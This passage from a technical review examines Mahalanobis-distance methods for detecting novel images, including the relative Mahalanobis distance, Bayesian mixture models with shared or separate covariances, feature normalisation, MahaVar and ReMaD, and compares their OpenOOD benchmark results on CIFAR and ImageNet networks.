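Whether B counts as new depends entirely on $\alpha$, and the training data are a poor basis for estimating it. Gershman and Blei give the expected number of classes among $N$ inputs as roughly $\alpha\log N$. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 50,000 training images, so $\alpha$ would be 0.92 and the probability that the next image shows a new class would be about 1 in 54,000. But the number of classes in CIFAR-10 was a choice made by its creators. Dundar and colleagues point out that training sets usually contain only the most common classes, and that people almost never collect the examples in the order a deployed system would receive them.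 They therefore started from a rough belief about how often new classes appear and chose the $\alpha$ that reproduced it in simulations.

Unlike the RMD, the formula also accounts for class size. A class with ten times as many training inputs as another gets ten times the weight, so the RMD cutoff for accepting an input into it is 4.6 higher. The benchmark datasets have classes of equal or nearly equal size, so they hardly test this.

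Linderman and colleagues measured AUROC and classification accuracy, neither of which depends on $\alpha$. They didn't check whether inputs assigned a 90% probability of being familiar are familiar 90% of the time. They may not be, because the odds change by a factor of 22,000 when the RMD changes by 20, and small errors in the Gaussians can easily add up to 20 over hundreds of features.

### What the model assumes about new classes

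The derivation gives the RMD a better justification than it had in 2021. If the classes are Gaussians with the same covariance, and the means of new classes are distributed like those of the known ones, then no score computed from the features can rank inputs better than $\tilde C$, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma (a standard result on likelihood ratios), and the RMD is nearly the same score as $\tilde C$.

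Under the model, point C has a 98% probability of being familiar, a result that depends heavily on the second assumption. With $S=B$, the mean of a new class cannot differ from the known means in a direction in which they all agree, so a displacement in that direction is no evidence of a new class. The RMD's blind spot to such displacements therefore follows from an assumption about new classes.

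The assumption is hard to believe when there are few classes. If one class is left out of CIFAR-10, the other nine means span only eight directions. The tenth mean will almost certainly lie partly outside them, which is impossible under the model. The assumption is even harder to believe for far-OOD inputs, since a black image from a broken camera isn't a new class of the same kind as cats and trucks.

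With $S=\Sigma_0$, the choice in the proposition, the squared distance never cancels completely in any direction. In directions where the known class means agree, the new-class Gaussian has twice the variance of the class Gaussians, so the score keeps half of the squared distance. C's probability of being familiar then drops from 98% to about one in a billion.

Linderman and colleagues used this choice for ImageNet and say it improved the tied model. The effect was much smaller than for C. The tied model scored 79.3% on near-OOD and 92.7% on far-OOD images, compared with 80.0% and 92.6% for the RMD. The sum over a thousand classes may also have contributed to the difference.

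### Evidence that class covariances differ

The assumption of a shared covariance had looked doubtful since at least 2020, when Kamoi and Kobayashi questioned it on theoretical grounds. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020) trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digit, with only three features before the output layer so that they could plot them. One class spread out almost entirely along a single axis, while the others had different shapes.

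They then gave each class its own covariance in larger networks, after reducing the number of dimensions so that the matrices had inverses. With house numbers as the novel data, this raised the AUROC of a CIFAR-100 network from 73.6% to 81.1% at the outermost layer they tested. The AUROC of a CIFAR-10 network barely changed (95.2% before and 95.0% after). The reduction in dimensions may account for some of the gain, because the shared-covariance score used all the dimensions.

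Linderman and colleagues tested the assumption on ImageNet, using 128 dimensions of a vision transformer's features. They computed a covariance matrix for each of the thousand classes and measured the distance between every pair of matrices:

$$d(\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2)=\sqrt{\sum_i\big(\log\lambda_i\big)^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_1^{-1}\Sigma_2$. The distance is zero if the matrices are equal. Estimates from a limited number of images differ even if the true covariances are the same, so they simulated that case too. The real distances were systematically larger than the simulated ones. Some of the excess could come from features that aren't Gaussian, since the simulation assumed they were, and heavy tails also make estimated covariances vary more.

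A class that varied more than average in one direction usually did so in nearly all the others, so some classes are more diverse overall than others.

*BayesTTA* (2025) adapts models trained on images and captions to changing data. It first tests statistically whether the classes share a covariance, then fits one covariance matrix or several depending on the result.

### Three models with separate covariances

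Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class takes more data than most classes have. With 768 features, one covariance matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, and ImageNet has around 1,300 training images per class. Linderman and colleagues therefore estimate each class's covariance using data from the other classes as well.

In their full model, each class has its own covariance matrix, but the estimate is pulled towards the pooled one. If $\hat\Sigma_k$ is the covariance observed in class $k$, the estimate is roughly

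$$\frac{c\,\Sigma+N_k\,\hat\Sigma_k}{c+N_k}.$$

The constant $c$ acts like a count of borrowed inputs. A very large $c$ makes all the covariances equal, while a small $c$ means each class's covariance is estimated mostly from its own data. An iterative algorithm finds the value of $c$ that makes the training data most probable.

The full model also changes the prior on the class means. Their covariance is now the within-class covariance multiplied by a single constant, so the full model doesn't become the RMD even if all the classes have equal covariances. The RMD depends on the class means being more spread out in some directions than in others.

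The diagonal model keeps only a variance for each axis, so a class needs 768 numbers instead of 295,000. Each axis has its own constants for the borrowing and for the spread of the means. The coupled diagonal model adds one scale factor per class, which increases all the variances of a diverse class together.

In simulations with two features, ten classes and 20 training points per class, all three models clearly beat the RMD when the covariances differed a lot between classes. Estimating a separate covariance for each class, without borrowing information from the other classes, worked well only when each class had enough points.

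### Results on OpenOOD

Linderman and colleagues then used the OpenOOD benchmark, with ResNet-18 features for CIFAR and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) for ImageNet. The last column shows how often each model correctly classified test images from known classes.

| Score (near / far AUROC, %) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMD | 89.83 / 92.42 | 80.17 / 82.97 | 80.03 / 92.59 | 80.4% |
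| Tied | 89.83 / 92.42 | 80.17 / 82.98 | 79.28 / 92.70 | 80.4% |
| Full | 90.63 / 93.50 | 79.22 / 81.20 | 70.66 / 86.31 | 76.8% |
| Diagonal | 89.14 / 90.86 | 79.22 / 82.88 | 80.60 / 90.85 | 76.5% |
| Coupled diagonal | 88.30 / 90.70 | 78.05 / 79.29 | 80.98 / 90.72 | 76.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the full model scored 0.8 points higher than the RMD for near-OOD images and 1.1 points higher for far-OOD images, about three times the standard deviation between training runs. On ImageNet, it scored 9.4 and 6.3 points lower. Linderman and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and suspect that a single constant $c$ is too crude for such large matrices. When they varied the number of dimensions, the full model stopped improving at about 128, while the two diagonal models did considerably better, especially on near-OOD images.

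The paper's abstract recommends these models especially when each class has few data points. The simulations support this, but the CIFAR results don't. The full model gained on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and lost on CIFAR-100, which has 500. None of the three models beat RMD's averages on CIFAR-100.

The coupled diagonal model had the best near-OOD result on ImageNet, 0.95 points above the RMD. But it was 1.9 points worse on far-OOD images, with the largest loss on textures, and its classification accuracy was 3.9 points lower. A developer could avoid this drop in accuracy by keeping the original classifier to assign labels and using the mixture only to detect novelty.

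Even the near-OOD gain is less reliable than it looks. It was 1.7 points on SSB-hard but only 0.2 on NINCO. SSB-hard is the set contaminated with known ImageNet objects, and the coupled model may have scored higher there because it is worse than the RMD at recognising them.

The gain also depended on rescaling and rotating the features. A diagonal model ignores correlations between axes, so Linderman and colleagues rotated the features to make the average within-class covariance diagonal. Without the rescaling and rotation, the coupled model's near-OOD score on ImageNet was 79.5%, slightly below the RMD's. But on CIFAR-10 the same preparation lowered the coupled model's score from 90.1% to 88.3% on near-OOD images and from 91.9% to 90.7% on far-OOD images.

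## 2025 and 2026: normalising features and other repairs

The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) is based on the idea that the plain distance (MD) fails because it includes too much of what familiar and novel inputs share. Müller and Hein attribute the failure to the features instead. They found that many networks produce features far from the Gaussians that MD assumes, mainly because the feature vectors vary too much in length. Dividing every vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians reduced MD's errors much more than subtracting the background did.

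They started from a puzzling difference between two transformers. SwinV2-B classifies 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly, but MD using its features accepted 58.2% of the photographs in NINCO, the hand-checked set of novel images. With features from a ViT-B, which has a lower accuracy of 84.5%, MD accepted only 31.3%.

### Feature vectors of very different lengths

Vectors drawn from a Gaussian in many dimensions have nearly the same length. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45, so about 95% of the vectors have a length between 30.6 and 33.4. Müller and Hein drew artificial vectors from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's features and compared their lengths with those of the real training vectors. The artificial vectors hardly varied in length, while the real vectors' lengths varied widely, both between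 and within classes, and had a long tail.

The classes also differed in how much they spread. Along a random direction, the variance of a SwinV2-B class typically deviated from the shared variance by about 51%, compared with 22% for the ViT-B. Scaling all the vectors to the same length reduced the deviation to 35% for SwinV2-B and left it unchanged for the ViT-B.

On SwinV2-B, short vectors got low distances and long vectors got high ones, whether or not the image was familiar. To confirm that length mattered, Müller and Hein multiplied the feature vectors of the novel NINCO images by a constant and left those of the familiar images unchanged. MD detected every novel image when they doubled the vectors' length, and none when they halved it or set it to zero.

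A vector of zeros can pass as familiar even though it belongs to no class. The simulation by Ren and colleagues, with one informative feature and 1,023 uninformative ones, shows how. A familiar input's distance is the sum of small deviations in all the features, whereas the zero vector deviates only in the first, so its distance is just 16. The table gives the average scores for longer and shorter versions of the same simulated inputs.

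| Simulated input | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1,024 | 0 |
| Familiar, 10% longer | 1,239 | 0.2 |
| Novel | 1,088 | 56 |
| Novel, 10% shorter | 876 | 40 |
| Zero vector | 16 | 16 |

A 10% change in length changes MD by much more than the 64 points that separate novel from familiar inputs. RMD barely changes, because the uninformative features cancel whatever their size. (The zero vector's RMD score of 16 is also clearly abnormal, since scores for familiar inputs have a standard deviation of only 1.4.) The two diagnoses therefore overlap, because uneven lengths are one source of the noise that the background distance removes. Normalising should leave less of that noise to subtract.

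### Scaling every vector to length 1

The repair replaces each feature vector $z$ with

$$\hat z=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert},$$

where $\lVert z\rVert$ is the vector's ordinary length. One computes the class means and the covariance from the scaled training vectors and scales each new input in the same way. Earlier researchers had done this with networks that already normalised their features during training. Müller and Hein applied it to ordinary networks without retraining them, and to RMD as well as MD.

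They tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on the five sets of novel images in OpenOOD. The table shows the average FPR95.

| Novel images | MSP | MD | RMD | Normalised MD | Normalised RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five sets | 52.7% | 42.5% | 41.8% | 34.9% | 38.9% |
| Near-OOD (NINCO and SSB-hard) | 65.6% | 62.5% | 58.8% | 52.9% | 53.3% |
| NINCO alone | 58.9% | 53.8% | 49.2% | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| Far-OOD | 44.0% | 29.1% | 30.5% | 23.0% | 29.3% |

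Subtracting the background lowered the overall error rate by 0.7 points, and normalising lowered it by 7.6. Doing both was worse than normalising alone. ViM, the best detector not based on the Mahalanobis distance, averaged 41.9%, about the same as RMD.

Plain RMD beat plain MD on 29 of the 44 networks. It lost on all four EVA02 transformers, three ResNets, two ConvNeXtV2 networks and six vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Once the features were normalised, RMD was better on only eight networks.

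On NINCO, the cleaner of the two near-OOD sets, RMD scored 4.6 points higher than MD before normalisation and 0.3 points lower afterwards. With normalised features, each distance did better on 22 of the 44 networks, and the split depended heavily on pre-training. RMD did better on 15 of the 18 networks trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes, but on only seven of the 26 pre-trained on larger collections. Subtracting the background can therefore still help near-OOD detection after normalisation, mainly on networks without large-scale pre-training.

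### What the subtraction costs on far-OOD images

The drop in performance on far-OOD images is clearest in the results for individual datasets. The table gives the FPR95 for two networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k.

| Network and score | NINCO | SSB-hard | Textures | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B, MD | 30.3% | 53.8% | 30.4% | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, RMD | 28.1% | 54.6% | 33.2% | 11.7% | 2.0% |
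| ConvNeXtV2-B, normalised MD | 22.4% | 46.9% | 26.5% | 7.8% | 1.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, normalised RMD | 24.7% | 51.6% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 2.2% |
| SwinV2-B, MD | 58.2% | 81.4% | 41.5% | 23.2% | 3.5% |
| SwinV2-B, RMD | 48.2% | 74.0% | 39.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| SwinV2-B, normalised MD | 31.3% | 62.0% | 28.7% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| SwinV2-B, normalised RMD | 34.4% | 62.5% | 36.8% | 15.7% | 3.9% |

On ConvNeXtV2-B, the subtraction helped on NINCO and hurt on all three far-OOD sets. On SwinV2-B, whose feature lengths vary a great deal, it helped or made no difference on every dataset. Once the features were normalised, the subtraction hurt both networks on every dataset, and SwinV2-B did 8 points worse on Textures and 6 points worse on OpenImage-O. A plausible reason is that normalising had already removed much of the noise, while the subtraction still discarded as much signal as before.

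The trade-off is sharpest on the three ResNets. RMD lowered their near-OOD error rates by 10 to 11 points but raised their far-OOD rates by 19 to 29 points, from 32.2% to 61.2% on the ResNet-50. The cancellation result would predict this, since the subtraction discards more than half of these networks' 2,048 directions. The ResNets also account for all of RMD's average deficit against MD on far-OOD images before normalising. Without them, both methods would average about 29%. After normalising, a gap of about four points would remain even with the ResNets excluded.

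Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite for far-OOD images on their ResNet-50, where RMD beat MD by 12 points of AUROC. Müller and Hein used a ResNet-50 with different weights. Over the same five datasets, MD averages about 67% on the OpenOOD network and 86.5% on Müller and Hein's, while RMD averages 83% and 85%. RMD's score differed little between the two networks, so its advantage over MD depended mostly on how badly MD did.

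### Where normalising does not help

Normalising raised MD's error rate on three networks, a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation. One of the two transformers is the ViT-B from the opening comparison, whose vectors have nearly constant lengths that don't correlate with the distance. Normalising raised its FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3%, and subtracting the background raised it to 30.8%. Neither repair had much to correct because the features already fit the Gaussian model.

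Results from a second network support the view that the features are the problem. Its developers fine-tuned it from the same ImageNet-21k checkpoint as the first, but with a different learning rate and different augmentations. It classifies slightly better, with 85.1% accuracy, but its feature lengths vary widely and MD's error rate is 54.2%, twice that on the first network. RMD lowered the error rate to 47.0%, and normalising the features lowered it to 38.2%. That is still ten points worse than on the first network, so uneven lengths explain only part of the difference.

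Normalising also helps with the artificial noise images on which both distances had often failed. A black or single-coloured image activates few features, so its feature vector tends to be short and MD tends to accept it. Müller and Hein repeated the 17 noise tests on 39 networks. MD passed every test on four networks, and normalised MD did so on 19. Normalising helped most after large-scale pre-training. Failures fell from ten to none on a SwinV2-B and from 14 to none on a CLIP-based transformer, but only from 16 to 15 on a ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet-1K alone. Müller and Hein did not run these tests with RMD.

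Normalising the features helped only the plain distance (MD) on CIFAR. Across eight networks trained on CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 fell from 52.5% to 44.1% for MD and stayed at 56.5% for RMD. Across five networks trained on CIFAR-10, it fell from 33.8% to 24.5% for MD and rose from 33.9% to 35.0% for RMD.

Normalising can also, in principle, fail badly where the subtraction works. In the simulation by Ren and colleagues, all features have the same within-class variance, so normalised MD ranks inputs almost exactly by the cosine of their angle to the nearest class mean. The cosine is about 0.12 for familiar inputs and 0.35 for novel ones, whose first feature is three times as large. Normalised MD would therefore rank nearly every novel input as more familiar than the familiar ones, while normalised RMD would still separate them. None of the 44 real networks shows anything this extreme, but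 a novel input that is an exaggerated version of a known class could cause the same error.

### MahaVar: using the distances to all the classes

MD and RMD both use only the nearest class. *MahaVar* adds information from the others. A familiar input usually lies close to one class and far from the rest, so its distances to the classes vary a lot. A novel input tends to lie at more even distances. The method normalises the features and subtracts a multiple of this variance from the smallest distance:

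$$\mathrm{MahaVar}(z)=\min_k \mathrm{MD}_k(\hat z)-\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_k\big[\mathrm{MD}_k(\hat z)\big].$$

Suppose there are ten classes and two inputs are both at a distance of 20 from their nearest class. The first input is at 50 from each of the other nine classes and the second is at 40, so the variances of their ten distances are 81 and 36. With $\alpha=0.1$, the scores are 11.9 and 16.4, so the second input counts as more novel.

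The theory behind the method describes an idealised network in which the class means all have length $R$, lie equally far apart and average to zero. For a vector of length 1 and ordinary squared distances to $K$ classes, the variance is then

$$\frac{4R^2}{K-1}\,\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by the class means. Moving out of this subspace lowers the variance and raises the novelty score. MahaVar thus treats as evidence of novelty the kind of displacement that RMD ignores. In all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many features as classes, $\rho$ was higher on average for familiar images than for novel ones.

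On ImageNet, averaged over a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B, adding the variance term raised normalised MD's AUROC from 87.8% to 88.6% and lowered its FPR95 from 47.4% to 44.7%. AUROC rose by 1.2 points on the ResNet-50 and the Swin-B but by only 0.3 on the ViT-B, whose 768 features are too few for a thousand class means to be equally spaced. The variance alone had an AUROC of 59.9%, so it is useful only as a supplement to normalised MD.

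Unlike MD and RMD, the method has a setting to tune, $\alpha$. *MahaVar* chose it using novel images, which for ImageNet came from OpenImage-O, also one of the test collections. On the ResNet-50, a version that uses a ratio instead of $\alpha$ did slightly better, with an FPR95 of 40.0% rather than 41.3%. The variance term can also make detection worse. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, it raised the FPR95 from 60.2% to 83.9%.

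The main comparison covers sixteen other detectors but omits RMD. Its results can still be roughly compared with RMD's because the tests follow the OpenOOD protocol, which Zhang and colleagues had used to test RMD. The MSP scores in the two papers agree to within 0.1 points on the ResNet-50 and about a point on CIFAR. The table gives average near-OOD AUROC, then far-OOD AUROC.

| Network (near / far AUROC, %) | RMD | Normalised MD | MahaVar |
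|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 89.8 / 92.2 | 88.7 / 91.9 | 89.2 / 92.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 79.9 / 84.2 | 80.0 / 85.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77.0 / 86.4 | 74.7 / 95.3 | 76.6 / 96.0 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 80.0 / 92.6 | 79.9 / 93.3 | 80.3 / 93.5 |

On near-OOD images, the 2021 method still matches or slightly beats the newer ones, except on the ViT-B, where MahaVar leads by 0.3 points. On far-OOD images, it trails on three of the four networks, by almost ten points on the ResNet-50.

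### Dropping directions instead of subtracting

ReMaD, Bolluyt and Comaniciu's version of the partial distance, discards the axes with the least within-class variance. These can be quite different from the directions RMD discards, which are those in which the class means agree.

In the two-feature network from the earlier examples, the long axis holds 90% of the within-class variance. ReMaD keeps at least 95%, so it would retain both axes, but keeping only the long axis shows how a reduced distance can differ from RMD. Point B, which breaks the pattern of its class along the short axis, would have a distance of 0 instead of 10, so the detector would miss it, while RMD catches it. Point C, the distant point that RMD scores as perfectly familiar, would have a distance of 54 and be easy to catch.

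The published gains are largest for far-OOD images on ImageNet, as the results for the three CLIP-type models show.

| Model, with ImageNet as familiar data (AUROC) | MD, near | ReMaD, near | MD, far | ReMaD, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 64.0% | 65.8% | 77.4% | 82.5% |
| SigLIP 2 | 70.6% | 73.6% | 85.6% | 90.5% |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 73.9% | 75.9% | 82.8% | 90.6% |

The gain on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was always below one point. ReMaD may be risky for a network like the vision transformer of Janiak and colleagues, which relied mainly on its low-variance axes, because ReMaD removes those axes first.

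Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested neither RMD nor the normalised distance, so it is also unknown whether dropping axes would still help once the vectors have equal lengths.

Another repair, *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026), fits a single Gaussian without class labels, as RMD does, but counts a large distance from it as evidence of novelty instead of subtracting it. It adds this evidence to a score based on the nearest training examples, found using normalised feature vectors. The Gaussian works best on different features, the smallest and largest values entering each activation layer of the network, which restore some of the information about size that normalising removes. The paper compares the method with ODIN, MD, a nearest-neighbour score and one other method, but not with RMD.
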